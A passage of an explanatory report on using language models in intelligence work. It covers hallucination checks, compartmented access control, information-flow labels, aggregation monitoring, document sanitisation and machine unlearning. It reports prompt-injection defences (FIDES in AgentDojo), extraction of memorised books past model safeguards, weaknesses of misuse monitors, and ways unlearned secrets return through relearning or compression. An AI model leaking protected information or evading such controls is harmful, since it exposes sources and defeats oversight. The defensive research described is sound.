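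The CEDAR team is trying to learn more from repeated questions by varying the temperature. It asks a question at several settings and tracks how agreement between the answers changes. The shape of that curve is meant to distinguish six states: stable knowledge, lucky guesses, stable misinformation, fragile misinformation, uncertain but correct answers, and ignorance. A lucky guess, for example, would presumably appear at low temperatures and disappear at higher ones. Hakkani-Tur told Adams that the approach beats standard entropy-based methods, but the article gives no figures.

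It also seems to mix up two of the labels. It applies "fragile misinformation" to cases where the model is confidently wrong at every temperature, and reports that no method can detect them. An error that persists at every temperature is surely the stable kind. Other research describes the same state under different names. *FAITH* (2026) has a category for questions that a model never answers correctly but always answers with the same meaning. *HACK* (2025) found confident errors in Mistral's models at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, with more at 0.5.

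Tan and colleagues' second model detected many self-consistent errors, though far from all, so the claim that no method detects them also looks too strong. But they sampled only at a temperature of 0.5. Some of those errors might have varied at a higher temperature, and the result may not hold for errors that persist at every temperature.

Rewording a question can also expose an unreliable answer. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found more than 50% inconsistency between prompts on tests such as Med-HALT, which covers medicine. They concluded that hallucination detectors really detect consistency, and that retrieval helps overall but can add inconsistency. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) looked at questions that models got right in some wordings but not others. On the typical question of this kind, tested in up to 30 wordings, a Gemma model answered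 correctly in only 17% of the wordings and a Llama model in 13%. If rewording a question changes the answer, the first answer was unreliable, but the more frequent answer isn't necessarily the true one.

### Asking related questions

A model may also answer a question correctly every time it is asked, yet change its answer when given misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%.

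They suspected that the model knew some of these facts only in isolation, so they also asked it about related ones. For a question about who held an office in a mathematical society, the related questions might concern that person's career. They combined the results as

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here *p*₀ is how often the model gets the original question right, and the other terms are how often it gets each of *m* related questions right. If it always gets the original right and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, *S* is about 0.77.

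Facts with high scores were more resistant to interference, but even they were fairly easy to disrupt. In a milder test with a single piece of interference, the Qwen model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest.

Calculating the score requires knowing the right answers, so it can't warn analysts as they work and is better suited to preparation. Before deploying the port assistant, the agency could test the model on the region's shipping companies and harbours to find out which subjects it has learned only in fragments. The agency would still need to check the answers, since *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) points out that a model's wrong associations can also be stable.

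### Checking each claim against its source

The most direct way to check a summary of supplied documents is to read the documents. The assistant can attach a reference to every claim, and software can then check that the cited message exists, that it contains the cited passage, and that the passage supports the claim. The last check is like the grouping test in semantic entropy, except that the claim doesn't also have to support the passage. For example, "The *Marisol* left berth six at noon on Thursday" supports the claim "the *Marisol* sailed on Thursday", even though the claim doesn't establish the berth or the time.

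Checking each claim against the source text would catch the machine parts, which no passage supports, even if the model invented the same cargo ten times. It wouldn't show whether the message is true. The software that checks whether a passage supports a claim is usually a language model too and can make mistakes, so an analyst should be able to open the passage with one click.

In its call for BENGAL, IARPA worried that a strict version of this check would do harm. It acknowledged that the successful ways of reducing hallucination tie a model's output to something like a quotation from a trusted document. But good inferences often have no such quotation behind them. For example, if three ships left late and the pilots' roster has gaps, an analyst wants to know that the port may be short of pilots. Because that inference doesn't appear in any message, a checker that requires quoted support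 would delete it from the summary.

ODNI's standards require analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. The assistant could likewise mark each sentence as a report or an inference. Software would require a supporting passage for each report and for each premise of an inference (here, the late sailings and the gaps in the roster). The analyst would judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises. An invention could still pass the check if the model labelled it an inference, but an inference without premises is easy to spot.

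### Slanted answers

An answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In BENGAL's original call, IARPA asked for ways to measure slant, for instance by comparing a model's output with a particular collection of texts, but it has since dropped the topic.

On foreign-policy questions, a tester can give a model the same crisis with and without real country names and compare its advice. The comparison needs many repetitions, because the advice varies even when the prompt stays the same. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that OpenAI's models gave inconsistent responses to a simulated crisis even at a temperature of 0.2. Anonymising the crisis made no significant difference to how much the responses varied. The models tested are now old, and the result covers only how much the advice varied, so a model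 could still consistently favour one country.

ODNI's standards call for analysts to consider alternatives, and a model asked for one might well suggest something the analyst had missed. Asking a second model seems wiser than asking the first again, because different models seldom made the same factual errors. However, slants may be more widely shared than mistakes about trivia.

Asking a model for a viewpoint that its documents don't cover can lead it to make one up. If all its documents on a dock strike come from the shipping companies and an analyst asks for the dockers' view, it will probably write a fluent answer that no source supports. She can use the answer to decide what to look for in the next intercepts, but she can't include it in her report as evidence of what the dockers think.

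## How can a model keep information from people not cleared to see it?

An accurate summary can still do harm if it reaches someone not cleared to see it. Suppose two analysts follow the port, but only one is cleared for the compartment that protects a human source there. The assistant must not give the other analyst anything from that compartment, yet McKinnon warned BENGAL's bidders that LLMs offer no failproof way to share information across levels of sensitivity.

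### What a model memorises

The danger is greatest if a contractor has fine-tuned the model on both analysts' files, because a model can memorize some passages and repeat them. The weights carry no classification markings, and nobody can pick out the ones that store the source's name and restrict access to only those.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether four commercial models would reproduce books from their training data. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They didn't have to get round any safeguards with Gemini and Grok. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less of the text.

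A famous novel is an extreme case, because it is copied and quoted all over the web, while a classified report might appear in the fine-tuning data only once. These models are also old. But a spy may need only one name from a report. Claude had safeguards against this kind of copying and still reproduced nearly the whole book, so an agency shouldn't count on a model's refusals to protect a secret in its weights.

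### Separate models, add-on weights and shared models

The safest remedy is to train a separate model for each clearance level, because a model can't reveal a report it was never given. Three levels would be manageable, but ten compartments allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of access. An analyst who belongs to three compartments needs either a model trained on only those three or three separate models, none of which can combine information from different compartments. Each model also needs its own testing and updates.

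Add-on weights require far fewer resources. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a table of weights *W* fixed during training and adds the product *BA* to it, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables that training adjusts. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, the add-on has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. An agency could train one add-on per compartment and load only those a user is cleared for. *SEQR* (2025) describes an earlier system, AdapterSwap, that controls access this way. Ordinary software decides which add-ons to load, so the check can be as strict as one on a file. However, separately trained add-ons may interfere with one another or fail to connect facts from different compartments.

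Some designs place access control closer to the model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) presents LOCKET, which gives full answers to requests with the right key and masks personal details in answers to others. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a shared model's internal activity to suit each user's permissions, without extra training. This is convenient for a company with a few grades of access, but any secret the shared model has learned stays in the weights that serve everyone, and nothing else protects it if the adjustment fails.

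Most secrets are better kept out of the model's weights and retrieved only for users cleared to read them. One model can then serve everyone, and a change in someone's access takes effect at the next search.

How well a system protects restricted text depends heavily on when it checks permissions. Many systems search everything first and then remove what the user may not see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. When the database enforced permissions during the search, leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes filtering after the search as insufficient on its own, because a single filter failure lets restricted text reach the model.

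Asking another model to judge permissions works less well than using a simple fixed filter. *ARBITER* (2025) used a model as the judge and reached 85% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, was 0.89, while a fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94, according to the survey.

Database checks depend on every passage having a correct label. If the rules change, someone has to update all the passages they affect. Completely separate stores are more secure but require duplicate copies of anything that two groups share. A sensible compromise would be to give the most sensitive compartments their own stores and use labels for everything else.

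### No reading up, no writing down

Permission checks on a search limit what goes into the assistant, but an agency also has to control where the assistant's output goes. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised the classic rules for this in the 1970s for the US military. A user may not read anything above their clearance ("no read up"), and a user working at one level may not write to a lower one ("no write down"). *History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems* (2010) explains that the second rule stops someone who has read a sensitive document from copying it into a less sensitive one.

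Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks the port assistant about a dock strike. After reading three newspaper articles, the assistant could still draft an email to an unclassified mailbox. Once its search returns a SECRET report, the assistant is working at SECRET and its draft is treated as SECRET too. The mail gateway then blocks the draft from going to the unclassified mailbox, even if the text contains nothing secret.

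The gateway decides from the label without interpreting the text, so even a hidden instruction that completely takes over the model can't change the decision. CaMeL's interpreter relies on labels for the same reason.

The rules don't guarantee that the labels are right. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) points out that a system could obey both rules even if every user had top clearance and someone had declassified every document.

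### How labels creep upward

Compartments make labels more complicated than a single ranking from least to most secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that lists everyone who may read a document. If a summary draws on two documents, only people on both lists may read it. For example, if one message is open to Ana, Ben and Carla, another to Ben, Carla and Dev, and a third to Ben and Eve, only Ben may read a summary of all three. A summary of two hundred messages may have no permitted readers.

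Label creep is the buildup of security labels as outputs inherit the labels of their inputs, until every document has every label and the labels are useless. Ordinary programs can limit it by tracking which inputs affected which outputs, but an LLM mixes everything in its input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that the only safe assumption, for now, is that an LLM's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

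Information-flow control is the branch of security that tracks labels like these through a system and enforces rules based on them. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that avoids reading sensitive text when it doesn't need to. Suppose the analyst asks the assistant to file a new SECRET report and then email the port desk about a meeting. An ordinary agent reads the report, which raises the agent's label, so the rules block the email. FIDES, like CaMeL, lets the main model handle the report by name without seeing the contents, so the agent's label doesn't rise and the email goes out.

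If the main model needs one fact from the report, a second model, like CaMeL's reader, reads the report and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The agency's rules may treat such a short answer as less sensitive than the report. But several short answers can reveal much more together, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

In AgentDojo's simulated office and bank, FIDES stopped every injection attack. With its security checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. AgentDojo doesn't simulate compartments, so this is only indirect evidence that FIDES would suit an intelligence agency.

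*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover leaks through the agent's choices. If an agent emails the port desk only when a secret report mentions weapons, even a blank email reveals that the report mentions them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes the more serious claim that FIDES leaves all its enforcement to the LLM, but Costa and colleagues describe a separate policy engine. The paper's own system, FLOWSEAL, also enforces its rules in code that the agent can't influence.

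Splitting work between several agents can also slow the spread of sensitive status. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents sharing 20-step tasks. Once an agent handled sensitive information, the agent was treated as sensitive from then on. They measured the share of steps taken in that state, where security rules might block them.

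Agents that could contact each other directly did best. In tasks with four sensitive steps, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points over the ideal layout. Adding agents lowered the share, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But a group in which every agent can contact every other has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links to monitor, or 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

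The simulation used no LLMs, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, even the ideal layout couldn't prevent the creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to lower labels. Starting a fresh session for each task would help, because an assistant with no record of the SECRET report can't leak it. *SPA* (2026) deals with agents that need to remember earlier requests, and checks their plans against the labels before they act.

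*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. These would be hard to use for secrets. If software rates a draft 5% SECRET, that 5% might be the source's name, so an officer can't safely release the draft on the rating alone. For now a person has to decide, as already happens with "tear lines", which mark off a less sensitive version of a report for wider release.

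### Four harmless questions

Even when every document is labelled correctly, a user can combine permitted answers to infer something he isn't cleared to know, which is called aggregation. Suppose a colleague outside the compartment asks the assistant when the agency issued reports about the *Marisol*'s crew, and it answers 4, 12 and 20 March. A week later he asks when the ship docked, and learns that it docked the night before each report. He then asks who from the port goes aboard before it unloads, and the answer is only the pilot. Finally he asks for the pilots' rosters for those nights. One name is on all three, so he has probably identified the agency's source.

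He was allowed to read every document behind those answers. Together they identify the agency's probable source.

In its call for the BENGAL program, IARPA asked for software that estimates, from a set of questions, how likely a user is to be seeking a particular secret. It also asked for a way to tell whether a model is trying to draw a secret out of its user.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking only recent questions isn't enough. Suppose the software reads the last twenty questions. The colleague can ask his first three, then twenty about the weather, then the fourth. The software then reads exactly what it would read if an honest analyst had asked about the weather and then the roster, so it must either refuse both people or answer both.

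The software therefore needs a record of everything relevant that each user has already learned. La Malfa and colleagues show that an exact record may need exponentially many states. Storing it can still take little space, because 30 yes-or-no entries can represent about a billion states. Working out which combinations of facts are dangerous is harder, and in the worst case takes exponentially many checks. A separate record for each user would also miss two colleagues who split the questions between them.

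### Scoring a series of questions

Tests of such defences show how many harmless requests they can block. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, divided information among several agents so that no single agent could reveal the secret. An attacker then questioned the agents one at a time. To make the test hard, the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan. The table shows results across 119 scenarios.

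| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step | 31–39% on two of three models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also considers what the questioner may be trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their histories and vote, and one objection blocks the answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Voting gives the best balance, but it would be awkward to use with compartments because the agents have to see one another's histories. An agency would need to run the checker at a level above every compartment it protects, which would make the checker a very attractive target.

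An analyst's own web searches can reveal secrets in the same way to whoever runs the search service. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, built 1,001 research tasks that combine private company documents with web searches. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability *P* that a list of searches reveals private information, then penalised an agent for each new batch of searches by

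max(0, *P*(all searches) − max(*P*(earlier searches), 0.5))

If the earlier searches scored 0.6 and the new batch raised the total to 0.9, the penalty was 0.3. A second penalty applied to batches that were revealing on their own. Training with both penalties cut the share of tasks with leaks from 34.0% to 6.5%, while the share that the agent solved rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training only to solve tasks had increased the share with leaks to 51.8%.

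The measured rate of remaining leakage depended on the judge. On 100 of the test tasks, the original judge found leaks in 7.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%. The classifier also needs a list of the private facts, so an agency's version would have to contain the secrets it protects.

*CAMP* (2026) keeps a running score of how much a conversation has revealed about someone and replaces the real details with consistent invented ones once the score crosses a threshold. That may suit a customer-service chatbot, but an analyst could easily mistake an invented detail, such as an employer, for real intelligence.

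False alarms are likely to be the main obstacle. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking steps. The monitors separated harmful conversations from harmless ones well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.95, but were poor at raising the alarm at the right moment. An alarm after the colleague's fourth answer comes too late to protect the source. The paper also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 series of questions a month could have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms to find perhaps one spy.

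This problem is probably worse in intelligence work, because analysts are paid to combine harmless facts into sensitive conclusions, and a diligent analyst may therefore look much like a spy. Scoring would be more practical if it protected a short list of very damaging secrets, such as the identities of sources, and sent suspicious cases to a person.

### Removing a secret from a document

An agency can share more if it first removes the secret from a document. It has to remove more than names, because other details can also identify people. If a report omits the pilot's name but describes what he heard on the *Marisol*'s bridge at two in the morning, anyone with the roster can identify him. IARPA therefore wants software that "verifiably" removes a secret and any details that would let someone infer it, while preserving the document's meaning.

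Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested how well sanitising interview transcripts prevents AI agents from identifying the subjects. They started with 53 interviews whose subjects an agent had already identified by searching the web. They sanitised the transcripts in various ways, then had agents built on three different models try again.

A system called AURA first uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify the speaker. It masks those passages and writes several possible replacements for them. One model then infers what personal details it can from each version, and another scores how much useful content that version has lost. AURA chooses the version that reveals least, and uses the usefulness score only to break ties.

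| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by an LLM, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier LLM anonymiser | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA protected people much better than removing names did, but it lost about a quarter of the information. It has no formal guarantee, and even a result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true identification rate of about 5%. The attackers also had access only to the public web, while the port's security service has the rosters and knows who was on the bridge. An agency should test its documents against an attacker that has the records its adversary is likely to hold.

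A badly chosen test can make poor sanitising look good. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, studied a score that compares a model's guess before and after it reads the text:

*d* = (*p* − π)/(1 − π), with negative values set to 0

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the true answer without the text, and *p* is the probability it assigns with the text. If π is 0.5 and the text raises *p* to 0.9, the leak is 0.8. If the text misleads the model and *p* falls to 0.1, the leak is 0.

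The researchers exploited this by swapping "he" for "she", "wife" for "husband" and so on in medical case descriptions. The swapped text got the best privacy score of the methods they compared on the same cases. But when they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave the patient's true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. An agency that consistently changed "pilot" to "crane driver" could also get a misleadingly good score until someone noticed the pattern, and its own readers would meanwhile have a false report.

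### The cost of withholding

In its BENGAL call, IARPA also writes that restricting information can itself threaten national security by preventing important collaborations and delaying urgent warnings. It therefore asks for technology that increases the flow of information while keeping the risk of disclosure low.

Suppose the compartment contains a report that the *Marisol* will carry weapons on Thursday. A coastguard liaison officer without access to the compartment asks the assistant whether the ship is worth inspecting. If the assistant searches only the documents he is cleared to read, it could accurately answer that it found nothing suspicious, and he might let the ship sail. A test for leaks would not count this as a failure. BENGAL's teams should therefore measure how often people who needed information got it, as well as how often it reached the wrong person.

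The assistant can't show the officer the report or tell him it exists, since its existence may be secret too. But the Bell-LaPadula rules, which forbid writing information to a lower classification level, allow writing it to a higher one, so software could pass his question up to the person in charge of the compartment, who could then decide whether to warn him.

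## Can a model be made to forget a secret?

Suppose the contractor who fine-tuned the port assistant mistakenly included a report naming the pilot who is the agency's source. Staff could delete the report from the document store in a minute. Removing its traces from the model's weights is much harder, because they overlap with those of every other report and access controls don't apply to them. Repeating the fine-tuning without the report would work, but it may cost too much. If someone had leaked the name online and the vendor's original training had picked it up, the vendor would have to retrain the whole model from scratch.

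Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove certain information. In its BENGAL call, IARPA asked for ways to remove what a model had learned about one person or from one sensitive document without otherwise affecting its performance, and said it was "not interested in filtering outputs". A filter blocks any answer that contains the pilot's name, but the name stays in the weights, where someone who stole them could look for it. Some methods described as unlearning are close to filters, because they detect sensitive questions and disguise the answers. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, consider these methods impractical as removal requests accumulate.

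### What counts as forgetting

Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which is the material to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set.

Making a model forget a secret is harder than stopping it from revealing the secret. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything hides a pilot's name but is useless, and one that fails to answer only when his name comes up shows a curious colleague that the name matters. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that nobody can tell the text was ever in the training data. A method can fail this test if it leaves the model's loss on the text noticeably lower or higher than if the model had never seen it.

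Successful forgetting can also produce falsehoods. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) describe an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother designed games. A model that had never seen those facts said the parents were a doctor and a military officer, and a model that had unlearned them said they were an actor and a professor. That is a good result by the definition above, but at the port the assistant could name an innocent pilot in the same way.

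### Raising the loss, and why it can wreck a model

The simplest method reverses ordinary training. The training program minimises

−L(forget) + L(retain)

where each *L* is the average loss on that set. Lowering the total pushes the loss on the forget set up, which makes the secret text less probable, while the second term is meant to hold the loss on everything else down.

A loss has no upper limit, so the program can always improve its total by raising the loss further on text the model has already forgotten. The loss is 13.8 when the model gives the right token a probability of one in a million and 20.7 at one in a billion. If the loss on the forget set rises by 10 and the loss on everything else rises by 4, the total falls by 6, which counts as an improvement even though the model has become worse at everything else. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the loss without a retain term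 quickly reduced a model's output to gibberish.

Adding a retain term doesn't prevent this reliably enough for an agency to depend on it. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared methods on the same set of invented authors. With a retain term added, raising the loss left the model with a usefulness score of zero when it had to forget 5% of the authors but 0.56 when it had to forget 10%.

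### Two gentler methods

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits how much the program can gain by pushing further. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives to the secret answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave originally, and β sets how soon the push against that answer fades. The expression can't fall below zero. With β at 1, the push drops to about 2% of its original strength once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. The model still deteriorates if training goes on long enough, but Zhang and colleagues proved that it does so exponentially more slowly. NPO was also the first method to give reasonable results when a model had to forget half of a test set.

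Representation misdirection (RMU) trains the model so that, when it reads text from the forget set, its internal activity at a chosen layer moves towards one fixed random pattern. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for any question about the forgotten subject, so they can't produce the answer. On other text, training keeps the activity close to what it was.

RMU is better suited to removing a broad subject than a single fact. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. RMU removed the occupations, but the model's accuracy on the same people's university subjects fell from 99% to 19%. An agency that wanted the assistant to forget that the pilot is a source would probably still want it to know which ships he brings in.

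Their own method, PINT, kept that accuracy at 97%. Instead of forcing all the activity into one pattern, PINT makes it carry as little information as possible about the next token of the secret text. They measure the remaining connection with a statistic called HSIC, which is zero only if the two are independent, and prove that

M − M₀ ≤ C√HSIC

*M* is the share of the secret text's tokens that the model predicts correctly, and *M*₀ is the share it would get right by guessing common words such as "was". *C* depends on the model and could grow during training, though it never grew enough in the experiments to cancel the benefit. The formula therefore links the quantity that PINT reduces to how much of the secret the model can recite, a link most methods can't offer. It covers only word-for-word prediction, so the model might still reveal the fact in other ways.

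### What the benchmarks test

Three benchmarks dominate the research. One is TOFU, for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the questions and answers, then try to make it forget two, ten or twenty authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The score depends on how much probability the model assigns to true answers compared with false ones, and whether that pattern matches the pattern in a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

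The MUSE benchmark tests methods for making a model forget BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. It also checks whether the model keeps its other abilities, and how well the methods handle large removals and repeated ones. In 2024, only one of the eight methods tested avoided severe leaks about what had been in the training data, and the methods couldn't sustain repeated removals.

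The third, WMDP, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer attacks. Li, Pan and colleagues wrote them for *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to test whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, so the ideal score is 25%, the score expected from guessing. WMDP tests the removal of a whole subject, so TOFU is closer to the case of the pilot.

The best 2026 results are good on some of these tests. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings of seven methods and compared how much ability models lost with each method for a given amount of forgetting. PINT had the best average score, 0.95 out of 1, and none of the other methods averaged above 0.90.

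| What PINT had to remove | Forgetting | Other abilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-attack knowledge (WMDP, 70-billion-weight model) | Accuracy fell from 53.0% to 27.6% | General exam score fell from 75.2% to 75.0% |
| Exact wording of news articles (MUSE) | Matched a model that never saw them | 91% kept |
| Facts in the same articles (MUSE) | Matched a model that never saw them | At most two-thirds kept |

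No method scored above two-thirds on the last row, which is discouraging for an agency because a secret is usually a fact that could be worded in many ways. On TOFU, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* reports 0.89 for forgetting and 0.65 for usefulness after removing 10% of the authors, compared with 0.77 and 0.56 for a version of NPO.

Some of the scores are unreliable too. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with certain facts and 30 without them, then tested how well standard scores distinguished the two groups. A common score based on shared words had a ROC-AUC of only 0.79. They also cite work in which rewording the questions raised the scores of some "unlearned" models tenfold. *K-Bench* (2026) adds that none of the three benchmarks checks an agent's tool calls or reasoning, so an assistant could pass while typing the pilot's name into a search.

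Facts that researchers add by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found this in models that process images and text. TOFU scores may therefore be a fair guide to how well a model can forget the contractor's mistake, but may overstate how well it can forget a secret from the vendor's original training.

### Why forgotten information comes back

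A model can behave as if it never saw a secret and still retain some knowledge of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They adjusted the first until its outputs almost exactly matched the second's in both languages, then trained both on Korean. The adjusted model relearned Korean much faster than the other learned it. Its weights had kept some knowledge of Korean that comparing outputs did not detect, much as a model treated to remove a backdoor can keep part of it.

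Further training can restore a secret even if the training data doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of ten invented authors and then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. Other questions about the same authors did little to bring the names back, but questions about different authors did much more if they had the same form, such as "What is the full name of the author born in...". With one unlearning method, these questions restored the names completely. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, training on unrelated material moved the weights back along the path they had taken during the removal.

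Intelligence reports follow fixed formats, so this could easily happen by accident. If the contractor removed the pilot's name in March and fine-tuned the assistant on new reports in April, the similar layout of those reports might restore the name. Yoon and colleagues reduced the effect by rewriting the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning it. An agency could do that with little effort, but it should also repeat its tests after every update.

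Compression can also undo unlearning. Agencies with limited hardware may store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which rounds it to one of 16 values. Unlearning usually changes weights very little, so rounding can erase the change. If the nearest available values are 0.5 and 0.6, a weight that unlearning has moved from 0.51 to 0.53 is rounded to 0.5, as it would have been without unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) gives an example in which compression brought back about 89% of the knowledge.

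Later results are less uniform. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested models with add-on weights. After 4-bit compression, accuracy on supposedly forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for one method and from 0.8% to 15.1% for another, while 8-bit compression did not undo the forgetting. The effect disappeared when the add-on was merged into the model before compression, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that its method still worked after compression on the Harry Potter books but less well on news articles. An agency therefore has to test the exact model file it will run.

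### Which methods resist best

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, trace the problem to which of the model's internal patterns a method changes. Text about viruses, for example, shares most of these patterns with ordinary text. Common unlearning methods concentrate their changes on the shared patterns, which harms other abilities. Further training on the subject then repairs the same patterns. RepSelect finds the strongest patterns in each planned change and suppresses them, so most of the change falls on patterns specific to the forget set.

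They then let an attacker train the models for ten more rounds on related material. Across 15 combinations of models and subjects, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was still 4 to 40 times as large after this as that of the best of five older methods. These ratios look more impressive than they are because the older methods had almost no effect left in some cases, but the absolute figures are still good. When one model was tested on biological hazards, the probability of a forgotten answer was 1.7% after unlearning and at most 3.3% after the attack. General exam scores stayed within one or two percentage points of the original.

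Copying the model is more thorough. Lee and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one, and it picked up the wanted behaviour without the hidden remains of the removed material. To save computing, they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then training it to recover the behaviour it had before the damage. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one that had never seen the material, and the process took 60–80% of the computing needed for full retraining. They showed this on small models with simple tasks, and an agency with enough computing for the strongest setting may prefer to retrain fully.

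Making forgetting more robust can also destroy too much of the knowledge a model should keep. Khan and Sohel's own method kept forgotten answers below 5% at every level of compression, but accuracy on everything it was supposed to retain also fell to about 5%, compared with roughly 50% for the other methods. PINT has the best record for forgetting and RepSelect one of the best for resisting recovery, but PINT's main comparison measured forgetting before any further training. Testing the two side by side under the same attacks would be very useful.

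### Leaving it out, or redoing part of the training

Material left out of the training data is much harder to bring out than material suppressed afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering a subject out of the training data made models more than ten times as resistant to later tampering as the best treatments of finished models did. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore medical knowledge if developers had removed the relevant tokens before training as if they had used RMU afterwards, but removing whole documents gave only a 1.5-fold advantage. *DETER* (2026) improved on filtering by also suppressing the subject throughout the original training.

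These tests probably understate the advantage of filtering when the information is secret. An attacker can teach a filtered model medicine from any textbook, but he can't teach it the pilot's name unless he already knows it.

If a secret does get into the training data, exact removal is more practical when the developer has divided that data in advance. In a scheme called SISA, the developer splits the data into *M* parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the report was in one of 20 equal parts, the developer retrains only that part's model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. *IDSISA* (2026) explains that this removal is exact because the deleted data has no influence on the new model's weights. If the models learn from each other, removal is guaranteed to be exact only if the developer also retrains every model the deleted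 data could have influenced.

*SoK* (2026) points out that dividing the data into more parts reduces the retraining needed for each removal, but each model then learns from less data and the developer has more models to maintain. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers the approach rarely practical for modern LLMs. That judgement is fair for a vendor's original training, but less so for a contractor's fine-tuning, which is far smaller. An agency that keeps separate add-on weights for each compartment has in effect already divided its data, and can discard one add-on and train it again. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way to reduce retraining: keep copies of the weights during training and restart from the last copy made before the document was used. If the document first appeared three-quarters of the way through, the contractor would repeat only the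 last quarter.

### What an agency could certify today

An agency with good records could certify that a model was never fine-tuned on a particular document, or that the contractor had retrained every part of the model that was. It would need a complete list of the training files and a search for copies, because the pilot's name may also appear in a later summary or translation. It could rarely certify this for the vendor's original training data, which it hasn't seen.

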